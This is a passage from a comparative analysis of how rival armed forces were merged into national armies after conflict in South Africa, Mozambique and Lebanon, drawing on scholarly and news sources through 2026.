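South Africa did try combining forces in roughly equal numbers before the election. The National Peacekeeping Force was meant to keep order during the campaign. According to *The Life and Death of South Africa's National Peacekeeping Force* (1995), it drew 1,131 members from the SADF, 1,089 from Transkei's army and 1,088 from MK. The SADF reportedly accepted the force in return for the ANC's promise to delay merging the armies until after the vote.

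Its commander, a brigadier from Venda, took up the post full-time only on 8 February 1994, eleven weeks before the election. He later admitted dismissing about 1,000 members, mostly MK men who were absent without leave. Others went on strike over pay. In April the force moved into the East Rand, a group of townships near Johannesburg where ANC supporters were fighting Inkatha supporters who lived in workers' hostels. A residents' leader described soldiers diving for cover and pleading for shelter. The ANC side had self-defence units, neighbourhood militias that the party had encouraged but did not control. The commander said their gunmen fired at the hostels from under and beside his vehicles, so the hostel residents took his men for attackers. A source in the force said its MK members were passing its plans to the militias.

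The new government soon disbanded the peacekeeping force. According to the 1995 article, the failure was a greater loss for the prospects of a truly national army than for the election. The trial was too poor to show that a mixed force can work only if one experienced army provides the framework. The peacekeepers had a few weeks of training and depended for equipment on the SADF, which Transkei's ruler, Bantu Holomisa, accused of refusing to supply any. The constitution had guaranteed the jobs of SADF members before the peacekeepers started training, so the force's failure did not decide the shape of the SANDF.

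### From the register to a rank

South Africa integrated former guerrillas individually, sending each to a unit the old army already ran. The process began with certified personnel registers. The SADF could take its list from its computers, but MK and APLA had incomplete records. Their members had also used false names during the war, and the planners refused to accept those names because the state had to be able to audit its payments.

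The guerrillas' lists kept growing. MK registered 27,801 people and APLA 6,000, and they added another 8,219 before the registers closed in October 1996. Nobody had defined who counted as a combatant, so some MK commanders included members of the self-defence units. "Because we trained them, that made them MK," one of them, Major Mbatha, said. A name on the list could bring a job or a payment, and a longer list gave a guerrilla army a larger claim on the new force. General Reich, a former SADF officer, toured the country to test late applicants. His committee included MK, APLA and British members. He asked men to draw the camp in Angola where they said they had trained. He turned away some who said they had pulled the pin from a grenade with their teeth, because he thought they had seen it in a film.

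The fighters then reported to assembly points, the best known being Wallmannstahl. The SADF supplied 2,000 of the 16,000 beds they were expected to need, although a few years earlier it had been taking in up to 20,000 white conscripts at a time. In 1994 most of the roughly 6,800 MK members at the assembly points walked out over living conditions, unpaid salaries, delays and the racism of white officers. Most returned within two weeks, but soon afterwards more than 2,200 left again. Mandela told them either to resign or to come back and face a court martial, and most came back.

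Those who stayed took an aptitude test marked out of nine. Anyone who scored six or more was considered officer material, and anyone who scored below three could not join. A placement board with members from MK, APLA, the SADF, the homeland armies and Britain then set each person's rank based on education, age, experience and seniority. It usually put MK officers a rank or two below where the ANC had placed them. The ANC had made Mbatha a lieutenant-colonel at 26, but the board told him that the SADF's majors were all at least 35 and made him a major. Some applicants learned to claim a rank two levels above the one they wanted.

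Former guerrillas then had to pass a set of courses, called bridging training, to keep the rank they had just received. SADF instructors taught the courses, sometimes in Afrikaans, which many of the students did not speak well. Anyone who failed a course twice was supposed to leave, but according to General Andrew Masondo, an MK veteran who helped to run the merger, the army usually lowered the person's rank instead.

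SADF and homeland soldiers did none of this. The army checked their files and wrote to say they now belonged to the SANDF. Masondo says even this check was an afterthought, introduced because some SADF members were behaving as if they were swallowing everyone else, an idea he rejected when he spoke to audiences.

The planners had made no arrangements for people whom the army could not use. Men on the registers had legally become soldiers, even if they were past the retirement age of 65, ill or illiterate. The army put 144 elderly veterans on paid leave because it had no procedure for releasing them. In August 1995, sixteen months into the merger, Modise announced a demobilisation scheme for former guerrillas who were unfit or unwilling to serve. It eventually made 9,809 payments totalling R242 million, or about R25,000 each. The planners had also intended to shrink the whole force after integration,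 but the government kept postponing the cuts.

### Who was in the new force

The expected numbers and the 1998 figures in the table come from le Roux. The November 2004 figures come from the defence department and are reproduced in the *Formation of the South African National Defence Force* chapter.

| Origin | Expected | 1998 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADF | 90,000 | 57,053 | 37,233 |
| MK | 22,000 | 11,738 | 9,313 |
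| APLA | 6,000 | 3,713 | 4,244 |
| Homeland armies | 11,000 | 7,243 | 5,402 |
| KwaZulu force | – | 1,788 | – |
| Recruits since April 1994 | – | 10,600 | 18,517 |
| Published total | 129,000 | 93,324 | 74,709 |

The parts listed for 1998 add up to 92,135, which is 1,189 less than the published total, so either the total is wrong or the list is incomplete. A separate official count of 9,580 recruits for April 1998 would widen the gap. The discrepancy is too small to matter much, since on either total about three fifths of the force came from the SADF and about a sixth from the two guerrilla armies. Comparisons between 1998 and 2004 need more care, because the 1998 figures include civilian staff and the 2004 figures do not.

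The units were mixed but the numbers were lopsided, and the former guerrillas' share of senior command grew slowly. By June 1995 two of them were lieutenant-generals and nine were major-generals, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform*. Georg Meiring, who had been the last chief of the SADF, led the SANDF until 1998. Change took longer in the lower ranks, and in 2005 le Roux estimated that about 65 percent of middle management was still white and from the SADF.

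### A referee, and whose rules

The planners chose the British team, BMATT, as adjudicator partly because of its experience in Zimbabwe. It checked courses and standards, sat on the placement boards and advised when the forces disagreed. Le Roux thinks BMATT was largely responsible for the merger's credibility. Colonel Lucas Sigela, a former APLA commander, said it protected the SADF at the expense of the guerrillas.

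Mbatha objected that BMATT had nothing to adjudicate, because MK's representatives did not know what a conventional army required and so could not challenge the boards' decisions. This seems a better criticism than Sigela's. Even if BMATT applied the standards honestly to every applicant, the result would still favour the SADF, because the standards were mostly the SADF's own.

Some evidence suggests that the boards ranked people too low. In late 2000 the defence department reviewed 2,015 serving former guerrillas and found that 384 of them, or 19 percent, deserved a higher rank. Of these, 106 were non-commissioned officers who should have been officers. The department was looking for people who might have been treated unfairly in the early intakes, so the proportion among all former guerrillas may have been lower.

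BMATT also reported racial discrimination to the defence ministry several times. One warning concerned senior officers' attitude towards former guerrillas in a Bloemfontein infantry battalion. On 16 September 1999, at the Tempe base near the city, Lieutenant Sibusiso Madubela shot dead seven white colleagues and a white civilian woman before another soldier killed him. His mother said white colleagues had victimised him for years. At his funeral, several soldiers defied orders by changing into APLA uniforms.

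The minister, the chief of the SANDF and Masondo all denied that the killings had anything to do with racial tension. The inquiry that followed, under Bethuel Setai, reported in 2001 that racism undoubtedly existed in the force. It found racist abuse, assaults on black soldiers followed by intimidation to stop them going to the police, indifference to their complaints, and black officers who had rank but little to do. Jannie Geldenhuys, a retired chief of the SADF, was a member of the inquiry, which makes it hard to dismiss the report as the winners' view of the losers. By then Siphiwe Nyanda, the MK veteran who had succeeded Meiring as chief, had also acknowledged the problem.

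Many former guerrillas concluded that the SADF had simply absorbed them. Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister after Modise, came close to agreeing in 2000. He pointed out that SADF members had kept their old service numbers while everyone else's began with 94 or 96, so a commander could tell from the number where a soldier came from. He did not think anyone had acted in bad faith, but said "something unequal has been done". Masondo answered that the country was violent in 1994 and could not go without an army while it built a new one. Namibia had completely disbanded its rival forces before independence, but a United Nations mission was in the country at the time.

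### What kept the peace

In South Africa, the government's side most needed a guarantee, because it was about to hand the state to a movement it had fought for thirty years. Its guarantee was the SADF, with its officers still in their posts. The guerrillas had less to give up than the rebels in the opening section's theory, who are afraid to disarm. In August 1991 MK sources counted 3,000 soldiers in camps abroad and 800 at home, while the SADF had about 77,000 on active service.

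The merger probably came too late to get the country through its most dangerous months. If the SADF had wanted to stop the transfer of power, it would have had to act around the election, when its own officers still fully controlled it. In October 1994 even the MK officers who had worked on the planning committee did not yet belong to the SANDF, and by June 1995 only about 10,500 former guerrillas did. Inkatha's men joined in 1996, so their places in the army cannot explain why Inkatha took part in the election or accepted the result.

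The promise of a merger may have helped the ANC's fighters to accept that the SADF would keep its weapons. But only about half of the 42,020 people on the MK and APLA registers joined the SANDF, and 10,999 never turned up either to join or to collect a payment. Still, no new guerrilla war followed. MK's members had won the government and could hope to change the army through it.

The exchange of the government for the army therefore explains more than the merger does. Turner argues that the ANC made concessions while it was weak and took more control as it grew stronger, and considers it a remarkable achievement that the old forces never mutinied. How remarkable it was depends on how likely a mutiny had been. The SADF had not revolted when the defence budget fell by half as a share of the economy between the early 1980s and 1993, or when President F. W. de Klerk forced out 23 officers in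 1992. But people who knew the SADF well took the danger seriously. Masondo, from the opposing side, said one reason for leaving its soldiers in their jobs was to keep them away from anyone who wanted to disrupt the transition.

The SADF's officers then lost control of the force within about a decade, mostly through retirement, resignation and paid departures rather than a purge. The state offered severance packages that paid most to those with long service, so they suited SADF members and were worth little to former guerrillas. By 2004, 55 percent of the SADF's uniformed members had left, compared with 37 percent of those from MK. The proportion of white members fell from 45 percent in 1994 to 25 percent in 2003. This resembles the slow, compensated loss of power in the worked example, but it does not prove that a faster change would have led to a coup, since officers close to a pension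 may not have wanted to fight in any case.

South Africa also had no force that lost both the election and the army, as ZIPRA had. The PAC came closest. It won five seats, and the fighters of its armed wing, APLA, entered a force run by others. But APLA was small, and its members' anger led to mutinous funerals and isolated shootings, not to a rebellion.

### The force in 2026

Former SADF officers no longer dominate the top command. General Rudzani Maphwanya, who started his career in MK in 1978, has been chief since June 2021, when The Presidency announced his appointment. The chief of staff, Lieutenant-General Michael Ramantswana, came from Venda's army, according to the Financial Mail's *changing of the guard* (2026). Arguments about the command now concern ordinary legal questions. In *SANDF Chief at 65* (2026), the Democratic Alliance, a rival of the ANC, demanded to know who had allowed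 Maphwanya to stay on at 65 and on what legal basis.

The force is in poor condition. In October 2026 parliament's defence committee complained that soldiers on operations were short of boots, uniforms, bulletproof vests, weapons and working vehicles, according to allAfrica's *Defence Committee Calls for Urgent Action to Reverse SANDF Decline* (2026). Eleven days later President Cyril Ramaphosa sent 510 soldiers to KwaZulu-Natal to support the police after violence over a court ruling on refugees, according to SAnews' *President deploys 510 SANDF members to KwaZulu-Natal* (2026).

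Much of the money goes on pay. The defence department overspent its salary budget by R3.6 billion (Westerdale, *Defence department overspent on salaries by R3.6 billion*, 2026). Later that month, it projected an overspend of R3.3 billion, and its minister warned that the department could collapse (allAfrica, *Defence Cash Crisis Puts Department At Risk of Collapse*, 2026).

The merger contributed to this at first. It guaranteed jobs in a force that everyone knew would be too large, and in 2000 staff took 57 percent of the defence budget instead of the planned 40 percent. But the guarantee cannot explain most of what has happened since. By 2004, more than half of the SADF's members had left and the force had taken on over 18,000 new recruits. *The 1.5% Defence Problem* (2026), from the South African Institute of International Affairs, blames three decades of governments that treated defence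 as an optional expense.

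## Mozambique: an army few wanted to join, and a second war

Mozambique's merged army had too few soldiers, unlike South Africa's, which had more than it needed. The 1992 peace agreement reserved 30,000 places for volunteers from the two forces that had fought the civil war. By early 1995 only about 12,000 men had joined, some of them against their will. The country still stayed at peace for twenty years. When the former rebels began fighting again in 2013, places in the army and police were among their main demands.

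Frelimo, the party that had led the war of independence against Portugal, had governed since 1975. Vines (2018), in *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*, traces its opponent, Renamo, to Rhodesia's intelligence service, which began arming and training the group, then 76 fighters, in 1977 in retaliation for Mozambique's support of guerrillas from Zimbabwe. South Africa took over as sponsor in 1980. Renamo became notorious for mutilating civilians, and a study of its former fighters found that 87 percent were forced recruits. It also had real support, mainly in the centre of the country, from people who resented Frelimo. By 1992 it had more than 20,000 fighters. The war killed close to a million people, according to Africanews' *Mozambique government appoints three former rebels to state army* (2018).

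By then neither side could go on much longer. The government had lost its Soviet-bloc backers, and Zimbabwe wanted to bring home the troops it had sent to fight Renamo. Renamo had lost most of its outside help and could no longer live off the countryside as drought spread. After twelve rounds of talks in Rome, President Joaquim Chissano and Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, signed the General Peace Agreement on 4 October 1992.

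### Half the army each

The new force was to have 24,000 soldiers, 4,000 air force personnel and 2,000 sailors, with each side supplying half of each branch. This quota favoured Renamo, which turned out to have little more than a quarter of the country's soldiers.

The army's total size was one of the last points the negotiators settled. The government had wanted 50,000 troops and Renamo 15,000. *Managing Arms in Peace Processes* (Berman, 1996) reports a theory that the government wanted a large army so that Renamo would have more places to fill and could keep fewer men hidden in reserve. *Profound transformations and regional conflagrations* (Malache, Macaringue and Borges Coelho, 2005) gives another theory, that the government hoped a large army would absorb some of the unemployed. On either theory, the government assumed enough soldiers would want to join.

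Tobias Dai, the government's army commander, and Renamo's Mateus Ngonyamo headed the joint commission responsible for building the army. Portugal, France and Britain also had seats on the commission, which worked under UN coordination. The commission proposed the budget, the rules for selecting soldiers and the names of the main commanders. In August 1993 it chose 50 officers from each side for a sixteen-week course at Nyanga in Zimbabwe, according to Peace Accords Matrix. They were then to train the first infantry battalions. The army had two commanders, one from each side, an arrangement Malache and colleagues call "a very odd compromise".

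The United Nations supervised all this through an operation called ONUMOZ, with up to 7,500 personnel. Its planners had in mind Angola, where the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi had gone back to war after losing an election in 1992. Just before the signing in Rome, Dhlakama assured a UN official that he "was not a Savimbi". ONUMOZ was to monitor the ceasefire, run 49 assembly points and make sure both sides had demobilised before the country voted.

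The agreement allowed six months for demobilisation. Berman calls this timetable impossible, and the first soldiers left the assembly points on 10 March 1994, about ten months after the last were due to leave. Aldo Ajello, who headed ONUMOZ, told Berman that neither side wanted to demobilise and that they took turns delaying. Renamo delayed for the first year because it expected the government to stop fearing it, and perhaps to drop the agreement, once its men came in from the bush. This is the commitment problem described in the opening section.

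Dhlakama changed his mind in October 1993 because the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, visited Mozambique and promised that the UN would not approve an unfair election, and because donors strengthened a fund to help Renamo become a political party. The fund paid out about 17 million dollars before the vote. A share of the future army does not seem to have been enough to reassure him. After October, the government caused most of the delays.

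### Why most soldiers went home

Every soldier who registered had to fill in a form that asked whether he wanted to join the new army. About 10 percent of Renamo's fighters and 5 to 6 percent of the government's soldiers ticked yes.

Neither leadership had expected this, and their reaction nearly stopped the peace process. The UN could not send anyone home until each side gave it a list of who was leaving and who was joining the army. Both sides held back their lists because a side that could not fill its 15,000 places would look weaker than the other. Soldiers who should have spent about three weeks at an assembly point spent months there. They staged 20 violent protests between January and April 1994, and in June about a thousand government commandos near the capital, Maputo, demanded their release and 24 months of unpaid wages.

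The figures below for soldiers registered and demobilised come from the UN's final report, as given in Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*. Those for soldiers who joined the army come from Berman.

| | Government | Renamo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the new army | 15,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Registered | 67,042 | 24,649 | 91,691 |
| Demobilised | 57,540 | 20,538 | 78,078 |
| Joined the new army | 8,691 | 3,662 | 12,353 |

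Other counts of those who joined differ slightly. The UN's final report gives 11,579, without a breakdown by side. Malache and colleagues put the army at 12,195 in February 1995, with 8,533 from the government and 3,662 from Renamo, the same Renamo figure as above. Vines also gives this total but calls it about five percent of the soldiers in the assembly points, although it is 13 percent of everyone the UN registered. At the time of the October 1994 election, the army had about 11,000 troops.

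On any of these counts, more men joined than had volunteered. If the answers on the forms were typical of everyone registered, there were about 6,000 volunteers. Some soldiers may have changed their minds. Berman's explanation is that the agreement did not require the two sides to respect a soldier's answer, so they put unwilling men on their lists. Ton Pardoel, who ran the UN's demobilisation unit, thought that up to 2,000 men ran away on the journey to the training bases or soon after they arrived.

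The balance between the two sides also changed quickly. At the start of September 1994 the army had 4,296 men from the government's forces and 3,478 from Renamo, so Renamo's share was 45 percent. By February 1995 the number of men from the government's forces had almost doubled, while Renamo had added fewer than 200 and its share had fallen to 30 percent.

Money was one reason why so few soldiers joined the new army. Anyone who left received six months' pay from the government and another eighteen months' from foreign donors, mostly between 7 and 24 dollars a month. A soldier who enlisted gave this up. He got a set of new clothes and was promised a wage nearly three times what the old government army had paid, but government soldiers who were still waiting for their old wages had little reason to count on the new one. The donors had added the eighteen months' pay partly to bring hidden fighters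 out of the bush. Men hurried to the assembly points to register for it, but it also gave them a good reason not to enlist.

The soldiers' experience of the war probably mattered at least as much. Most Renamo fighters had never chosen to be soldiers, and the government had filled its ranks by raiding villages, markets and schools. One government battalion in the far west had shrunk to 40 men, who had not been paid for more than a year and lived by fishing, gardening and petty trade. When the government surveyed some 16,000 of its soldiers in 1992, about 97 percent wanted to return to a district where they had family and friends.

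In Mozambique, Renamo's leaders negotiated for a share of the army, but most of their followers chose not to join it. For an ordinary fighter, going home with two years' pay was better than serving in the army as a guarantee for their leaders. The bargaining theory in the opening section doesn't account for this difference because it treats the rebels as a single party.

The payments did much of what army jobs are supposed to do, which is keep former soldiers from fighting again. At first it was unclear how well they worked. In February 1996 the head of the International Organization for Migration's mission in Mozambique told Berman that about half of the demobilised soldiers had returned successfully to civilian life, and that 20,000 to 30,000 might still cause trouble. Vines puts the success rate for that year at 87 percent. Berman worried that the scheme had created a large group of angry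 men who knew how to fight and expected more money. They did protest, but the end of the payments did not restart the war.

### What Renamo kept

Neither side gave up all its weapons. The UN registered about 111,500 weapons and vehicles from the soldiers who reported to it, and inspections of 744 other sites turned up 46,000 more weapons. Berman says this was known to be a small part of what existed, and that UN staff suspected both sides of handing in their worst weapons. The UN destroyed very little of what it collected and gave the rest to the new army. Ajello thought forcing the two sides to disarm would wreck the peace.

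Renamo also kept some of its men. The Rome agreement let it have armed bodyguards with police status until the 1994 election, after which the police were to protect its leaders. Dhlakama could have his guards trained as policemen, but the government insisted they would then have to obey police orders, and in January 1998 he refused. Several hundred armed men stayed in two districts of Sofala province, in central Mozambique, and a smaller group escorted Dhlakama. The government tolerated this until 2013. Vines saw the escort line up in 2010 and describes old weapons and shoes that were falling off.

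Dhlakama had good reason to value these men above Renamo's share of the army, because the joint command ended within a year of the election. It was the only arrangement that had given Renamo an equal say in how the army was used. In March 1995, after soldiers mutinied in Maputo, Chissano proposed replacing it with a single chain of command, and the army soon had one chief of staff.

Renamo later complained that the army discriminated against the Renamo officers who had stayed, and their careers were on the agenda in the talks of 2016 and 2017. The agreement that followed in 2018 gives the complaint some support, because it defines the "incorporation" of Renamo's officers as correcting situations that had harmed their promotion and access to command. The government probably wouldn't have signed that if it thought all of them had been treated fairly, though it may have accepted the wording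 to get a deal.

Some careers may have stalled for reasons other than discrimination. By September 1994 the army had rejected 470 men from both sides because they were unfit or wore insignia above their real rank. Some of Renamo's commanders had little education, and in 1995 the party sought money for driving lessons so that Faustino Adriano, its long-time military chief of staff, could find work.

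The merged army probably deserves little credit for the twenty years of peace. It was small and short of transport and supplies, and it contained fewer than one in six of Renamo's registered fighters. The UN operation left in 1995, so outside protection cannot explain most of those years either. It seems to have mattered more that the foreign sponsors had gone, the fighters were exhausted and had been paid to go home, and Renamo had gained something from the election. Chissano beat Dhlakama by 53 percent to 34, but Frelimo took only 129 of the 250 seats in parliament. Dhlakama's armed men may also have helped by giving him some of the security the army was supposed to provide.

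### Back to war

Renamo had its best chance of power in 1999, when Dhlakama almost won the presidency. allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026), a newsletter article from October, says he was on course for a possible victory when the electoral authorities sent technicians to change the results. Vines says only that some people believe he won. Renamo organised protests across the country in November 2000, and 40 people died in the violence.

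Renamo's position then got steadily worse. Armando Guebuza, who won the presidency for Frelimo in 2004, set out to dominate the whole country. In the 2009 election Frelimo took 75 percent of the vote and won majorities in all of Renamo's former strongholds. Renamo's seats fell from 90 to 51, and its state subsidy, which depended on seats, fell too.

Dhlakama was running out of money to keep his followers loyal. Many former fighters also had a grievance about pensions. Government soldiers with ten years' service qualified for a pension because they had paid contributions from their wages. Renamo's men had received no wages and so had made no contributions, and Frelimo refused to extend the scheme to them. In March 2012 about 300 former Renamo fighters and Dhlakama's guards clashed with riot police in the northern city of Nampula. That October Dhlakama moved to an old guerrilla base in the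 Gorongosa area of Sofala.

The fighting began in April 2013. Riot police raided two of Renamo's local offices, Renamo killed four policemen in an attack on a police station, and its men then started shooting at traffic on the main road between the north and south of the country. In October the merged army, which was created nineteen years earlier and included members from both sides, captured the base of Renamo's leader, Dhlakama, and he fled into the mountains.

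The treatment of Renamo's officers cannot explain the timing of this war. The joint command had ended eighteen years earlier, in 1995, while Renamo's votes and income had collapsed much more recently. Large coal and gas finds had also made control of the state more valuable, and Vines thinks Renamo wanted a new deal with Frelimo partly to get a share of the proceeds.

Electoral exclusion is not a complete explanation either. Renamo had a stronger claim to have been cheated in the 1999 election, but it responded with demonstrations, perhaps because it could still hope to win the next one. By 2013 the guards and their weapons were the only strong leverage Dhlakama had left, and he used them to put pressure on the government rather than to capture towns.

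Military posts suited this kind of bargaining because they appealed to the men in the bush as well as to their leaders. But they were always one demand among several. A deal in September 2014 offered Renamo jobs in the army and police, an amnesty and a larger role for the parties in running elections. Renamo gained seats in the election the next month.

The military part of that deal failed. Observers from nine countries were to watch Renamo's remaining forces disarm within 135 days, and the government said it would take 200 of the fighters into the army and 100 into the police. Renamo never supplied a list of names. Some of its fighters told the observers they were tired of being on standby after more than twenty years, but its leaders did not want to give up their main source of leverage. Vines thinks the government was not serious either. The observers' mandate ran out in May 2015.

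A more violent round of fighting followed, this time over territory. Renamo wanted to appoint the governments of the provinces where Dhlakama had won the most votes in 2014. After a bill to allow this failed, he threatened to take the provinces by force, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *The Declaration of Cessation of Military Hostilities (DCMH)*. The fighting stopped in December 2016, when Dhlakama declared a truce.

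### Posts first, disarmament second

Guebuza's successor, Filipe Nyusi, then negotiated directly with Dhlakama. Dhlakama died in May 2018, and his successor, Ossufo Momade, continued the talks. In July the place of Renamo's fighters in the army and police was still "a major sticking point", as AFP's *Mozambique president signals peace talks breakthrough* (2018) put it. Nyusi and Momade signed a memorandum on military affairs on 6 August.

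The 1992 agreement had tried to form the army and demobilise the fighters at the same time. The *Memorandum of Understanding on Military Affairs* (PA-X, 2018) dealt with officers' ranks and posts first. Renamo would submit a list of officers whose rank or post needed correcting, and a joint group with two members from each side would examine each case. The whole process would take no more than 120 days. Only then would Renamo give details of its armed men and weapons and begin to disarm. This order protected Renamo by letting it see whether the government kept its first promise before it gave up the means to enforce the others.

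This merger was much narrower than the first. The memorandum covered senior army posts for Renamo's officers and police jobs for some of its fighters, and everyone else was to return to civilian life. The officers could rise to the "highest hierarchical level" of the army, but competence and merit were to take priority, which left plenty of room for argument about who was qualified and which posts counted. In December 2018 the defence ministry made three of Renamo's generals directors of operations, military information and communications, Africanews reported. Chatham House, the London think tank, described some of the new senior posts for former fighters as symbolic, which would mean that they gave the officers rank and a salary but did little to protect their party.

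Disarmament went ahead anyway. The fighters began to register in July 2019, and on 6 August Nyusi and Momade signed a final peace agreement, the Maputo accord. A breakaway group led by the Renamo commander Mariano Nhongo rejected Momade's leadership and carried out attacks in central Mozambique until security forces killed Nhongo in 2021. The programme covered 5,221 fighters, 257 of them women, according to Maputo Accord's *Disarmament, Demobilisation and Reintegration*. The last of Renamo's 16 bases closed in 2023, and Momade handed Nyusi a final AK-47.

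The government has been much slower to keep its commitments. It had agreed to take 300 former fighters into the police, but ten joined in 2018 and another 36 began training in 2021, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Police Reform*. The new settlement also included pensions, a grievance from the 1990s, but when the last base closed, Momade was still asking for all of them to be paid, according to Mozambique Insights. In August 2025 a Mozambican organisation, the Institute for Multiparty Democracy, called the programme's administration "ineffective" and said that critical problems remained (Club of Mozambique).

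Renamo is now in a poor position to insist. Its candidate finished behind the runner-up, Venâncio Mondlane, in the 2024 presidential election. Mondlane's supporters protested in the streets for weeks because they believed that Frelimo had stolen the vote. Mondlane has no former guerrillas to place in the army, so the military agreements did not address this dispute. President Daniel Chapo and nine parties began a national dialogue with an agreement in March 2025, but Mondlane's party still had no seat on the dialogue's organising committee in July 2026, according to allAfrica. Meanwhile, the army is fighting a separate insurgency that began in 2017 in the northern province of Cabo Delgado.

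Renamo's secretary-general, Clementina Bomba, resigned in November 2026 over the party's internal conflicts and lack of money, according to Jornal Notícias' *Clementina Bomba deixa cargo de SG da Renamo* (2026). Dhlakama had responded to a similar decline in 2013 by returning to his armed men in Gorongosa. Momade has given up the bases, and the fighters still waiting for what the government promised them depend on its goodwill.

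## Lebanon: a mixed army beside an armed party

Hezbollah, a Shia party backed by Iran, kept its whole fighting force after Lebanon's civil war of 1975 to 1990, whereas Renamo kept a few hundred armed men outside Mozambique's merged army. Hezbollah then built a much larger force. Lebanon's national army mixed soldiers of different religions in its units and has held together since, partly by staying out of fights that might divide it. In August 2025 the government decided to bring all weapons under state control, which would mean disarming Hezbollah.

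Lebanon divides public posts among its religious communities, or sects. The largest are the Maronites, who are Catholics, and the Sunni and Shia Muslims. The Druze are a smaller community with their own mountain heartland. The president and the army commander are Maronites.

### How the army broke up

When the civil war began, Maronites held 58 percent of the Lebanese army's officer posts, while about 60 percent of ordinary soldiers were Shia, according to Florence Gaub's *Rebuilding Armed Forces* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2011). Gaub attributes the gap mainly to wealth, schooling and the Maronites' attachment to a state they had helped to found, noting that many Shia candidates failed the officers' tests.

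*The Lebanese Army*, by Oren Barak, the other main scholar of this army, also traces a change from Christian dominance to power sharing. But according to *National Security in Divided Societies* (Lord and Mouawad, 2015), Barak found that the officer corps was evenly balanced well before the 1989 peace agreement required it. If he is right, a balanced officer corps was not enough to hold the army together, because the army was still divided in 1989.

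The army usually split when given an order that one community could not accept. Before the war, politicians disagreed about whether it should act against the Palestinian fighters based in Lebanon, and it entered the war without a clear mandate. In the first eight months only 5 percent of its soldiers deserted, compared with 24 percent of the police, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Lebanon's Army in Limbo*. Then in January 1976 a young Sunni officer, Ahmad al-Khatib, led a breakaway that about 3,000 soldiers joined.

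In September 1983 the army's 8th Brigade fought Druze militias in the mountains, and its Druze soldiers deserted. In February 1984 the army command ordered the shelling of parts of Beirut held by Amal, then the leading Shia militia. Amal's leader, Nabih Berri, called on Shia soldiers to disobey and join him, and many did. According to Picard's *The Demobilization of the Lebanese Militias* (1999), the army's Sixth Brigade, about 2,000 men, sided with him. Christian soldiers stationed in West Beirut then left for East Beirut.

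Most brigades at that time drew their men from one sect, so the army split along existing sectarian lines. A militia that won over a brigade gained a working unit with its officers and equipment.

The last split was among Christians. In 1990 General Michel Aoun, who commanded part of the army, went to war with the Lebanese Forces, which despite its name was the largest Christian militia. Soldiers and militiamen killed each other for months, and this later affected who could join the rebuilt army.

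### What the Taif agreement said

Members of Lebanon's parliament accepted a peace agreement at Taif in Saudi Arabia in October 1989. It called for disbanding the militias and strengthening the regular forces. The army was to extend the state's authority over the whole country with the help of the Syrian army, which had about 30,000 troops in Lebanon.

Accounts differ on whether the agreement exempted Hezbollah. Lord and Mouawad say it let the party keep its arms as a resistance movement against Israel, which then occupied part of southern Lebanon. The Arab Reform Initiative lists Hezbollah among the militias that were supposed to disarm together. The second account fits better with the government's subsequent declaration of 28 March 1991, which covered all militias, Lebanese and foreign. Picard describes the exemption as unofficial and says later governments justified it by calling Hezbollah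 a "resistance" force. So the exemption seems to have come from how Lebanon and Syria applied the agreement.

### Rebuilding the army

The militias had until 30 April 1991 to hand in their heavy weapons, and nobody collected their small arms. Much of the heavy equipment never reached the Lebanese army. The Progressive Socialist Party, the main Druze militia, gave its heavy weapons to Syria and secretly sold some to fighters in Yugoslavia. The Lebanese Forces also sold weapons abroad and hid others in the mountains.

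A law passed that June provided for 6,000 militiamen to enter the regular forces in a first phase, but there was never a second. According to Picard, the Druze party asked for 3,300 places, the Lebanese Forces for 8,600, and Amal for even more. A Lebanese officer interviewed for the Arab Reform Initiative's account remembered longer lists, with 20,000 names from the Lebanese Forces and 12,000 from the other two combined. The army had only ten working brigades, with room for 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers in all, so it could not have taken everyone by either count.

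Estimates of how many militia members joined range from about 3,000 to 6,000. The Arab Reform Initiative gives 3,075, Gaub gives 4,000, and Picard says that 6,000 had joined by October 1993, of whom 5,000 were Muslims and only a few dozen were officers. Picard's figure is probably higher partly because it includes men who went to the police and customs, as 160 of the first 800 entrants from the Druze party did. Some of Amal's entrants had never fought and got their posts through the party.

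The Druze party placed about 1,300 of its 3,300 applicants in the army. The Lebanese Forces placed a few hundred at most, and many of those soon left. The militia had asked that some of its units enter whole and that the army stay organised by region and sect. The army command refused, and sent unwanted recruits to remote barracks. Gaub thinks the army could not forgive a militia that had fought it and set itself up as a rival Christian army. The Arab Reform Initiative adds that the Lebanese Forces did not fit an army under Syrian influence. The Lebanese Forces got the smallest share of the army, though they perhaps had the most to fear from the new order it would uphold.

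The Lebanese Forces kept some of its weapons and sent more than 500 fighters abroad. The government dissolved it as a political party in 1994 after blaming it for a church bombing. Its leader, Samir Geagea, was almost the only militia leader to face trial for his part in the war. Picard found that the militia's remaining armed activity never seriously threatened the state. With Syrian troops in the country, excluding one militia did not restart the war, but it left many Christians feeling that they had lost.

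So the rebuilding mostly meant reuniting the army's own fragments. The army took back about 3,000 Christians who had fought under Aoun. General Emile Lahoud, the new commander, broke up the single-sect brigades and mixed their soldiers, a process the Lebanese call *damj*, or fusion. The command also rotated brigades between regions so that soldiers did not stay long among their own community.

Officers' posts follow a more complicated pattern. If a company commander is Sunni, his deputy should be a Christian, perhaps Greek Orthodox, and the brigade commander above them should be a Christian from a different church. Six officers from the main communities sit on a Military Council, nicknamed the "Confessional Council".

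Since 1990 the military academy has also divided its places equally between Christians and Muslims. The quota was meant to limit the number of Christians, but it now favours them. About 300 Christians apply each year, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 Muslims, so a Christian applicant is roughly seven to ten times as likely to get in. Muslim groups often call for an end to the rule. Without it, the army might soon have few Christian officers, which is the kind of imbalance the rule exists to prevent.

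The law that admitted the militiamen also brought back conscription, which lasted until 2007. Conscription brought young men from every community into the army, including Christians, who seldom volunteered. About 6.6 percent of the conscripts had served in a militia. Leaders of the Lebanese Forces hoped that compulsory service would strengthen young Christians' wish for a region of their own, so they evidently did not expect the army to make these conscripts loyal citizens.

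Lahoud also revived Shehabism, a doctrine named after the army's first commander, Fuad Shehab, who had refused to use the army in the political crisis of 1958. It held that officers should be loyal to the state and take no side in quarrels between Lebanese parties. Members of a mixed officer corps could share this principle, and it later gave commanders a respectable reason to disobey the government.

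### Syria enforces the peace and spares Hezbollah

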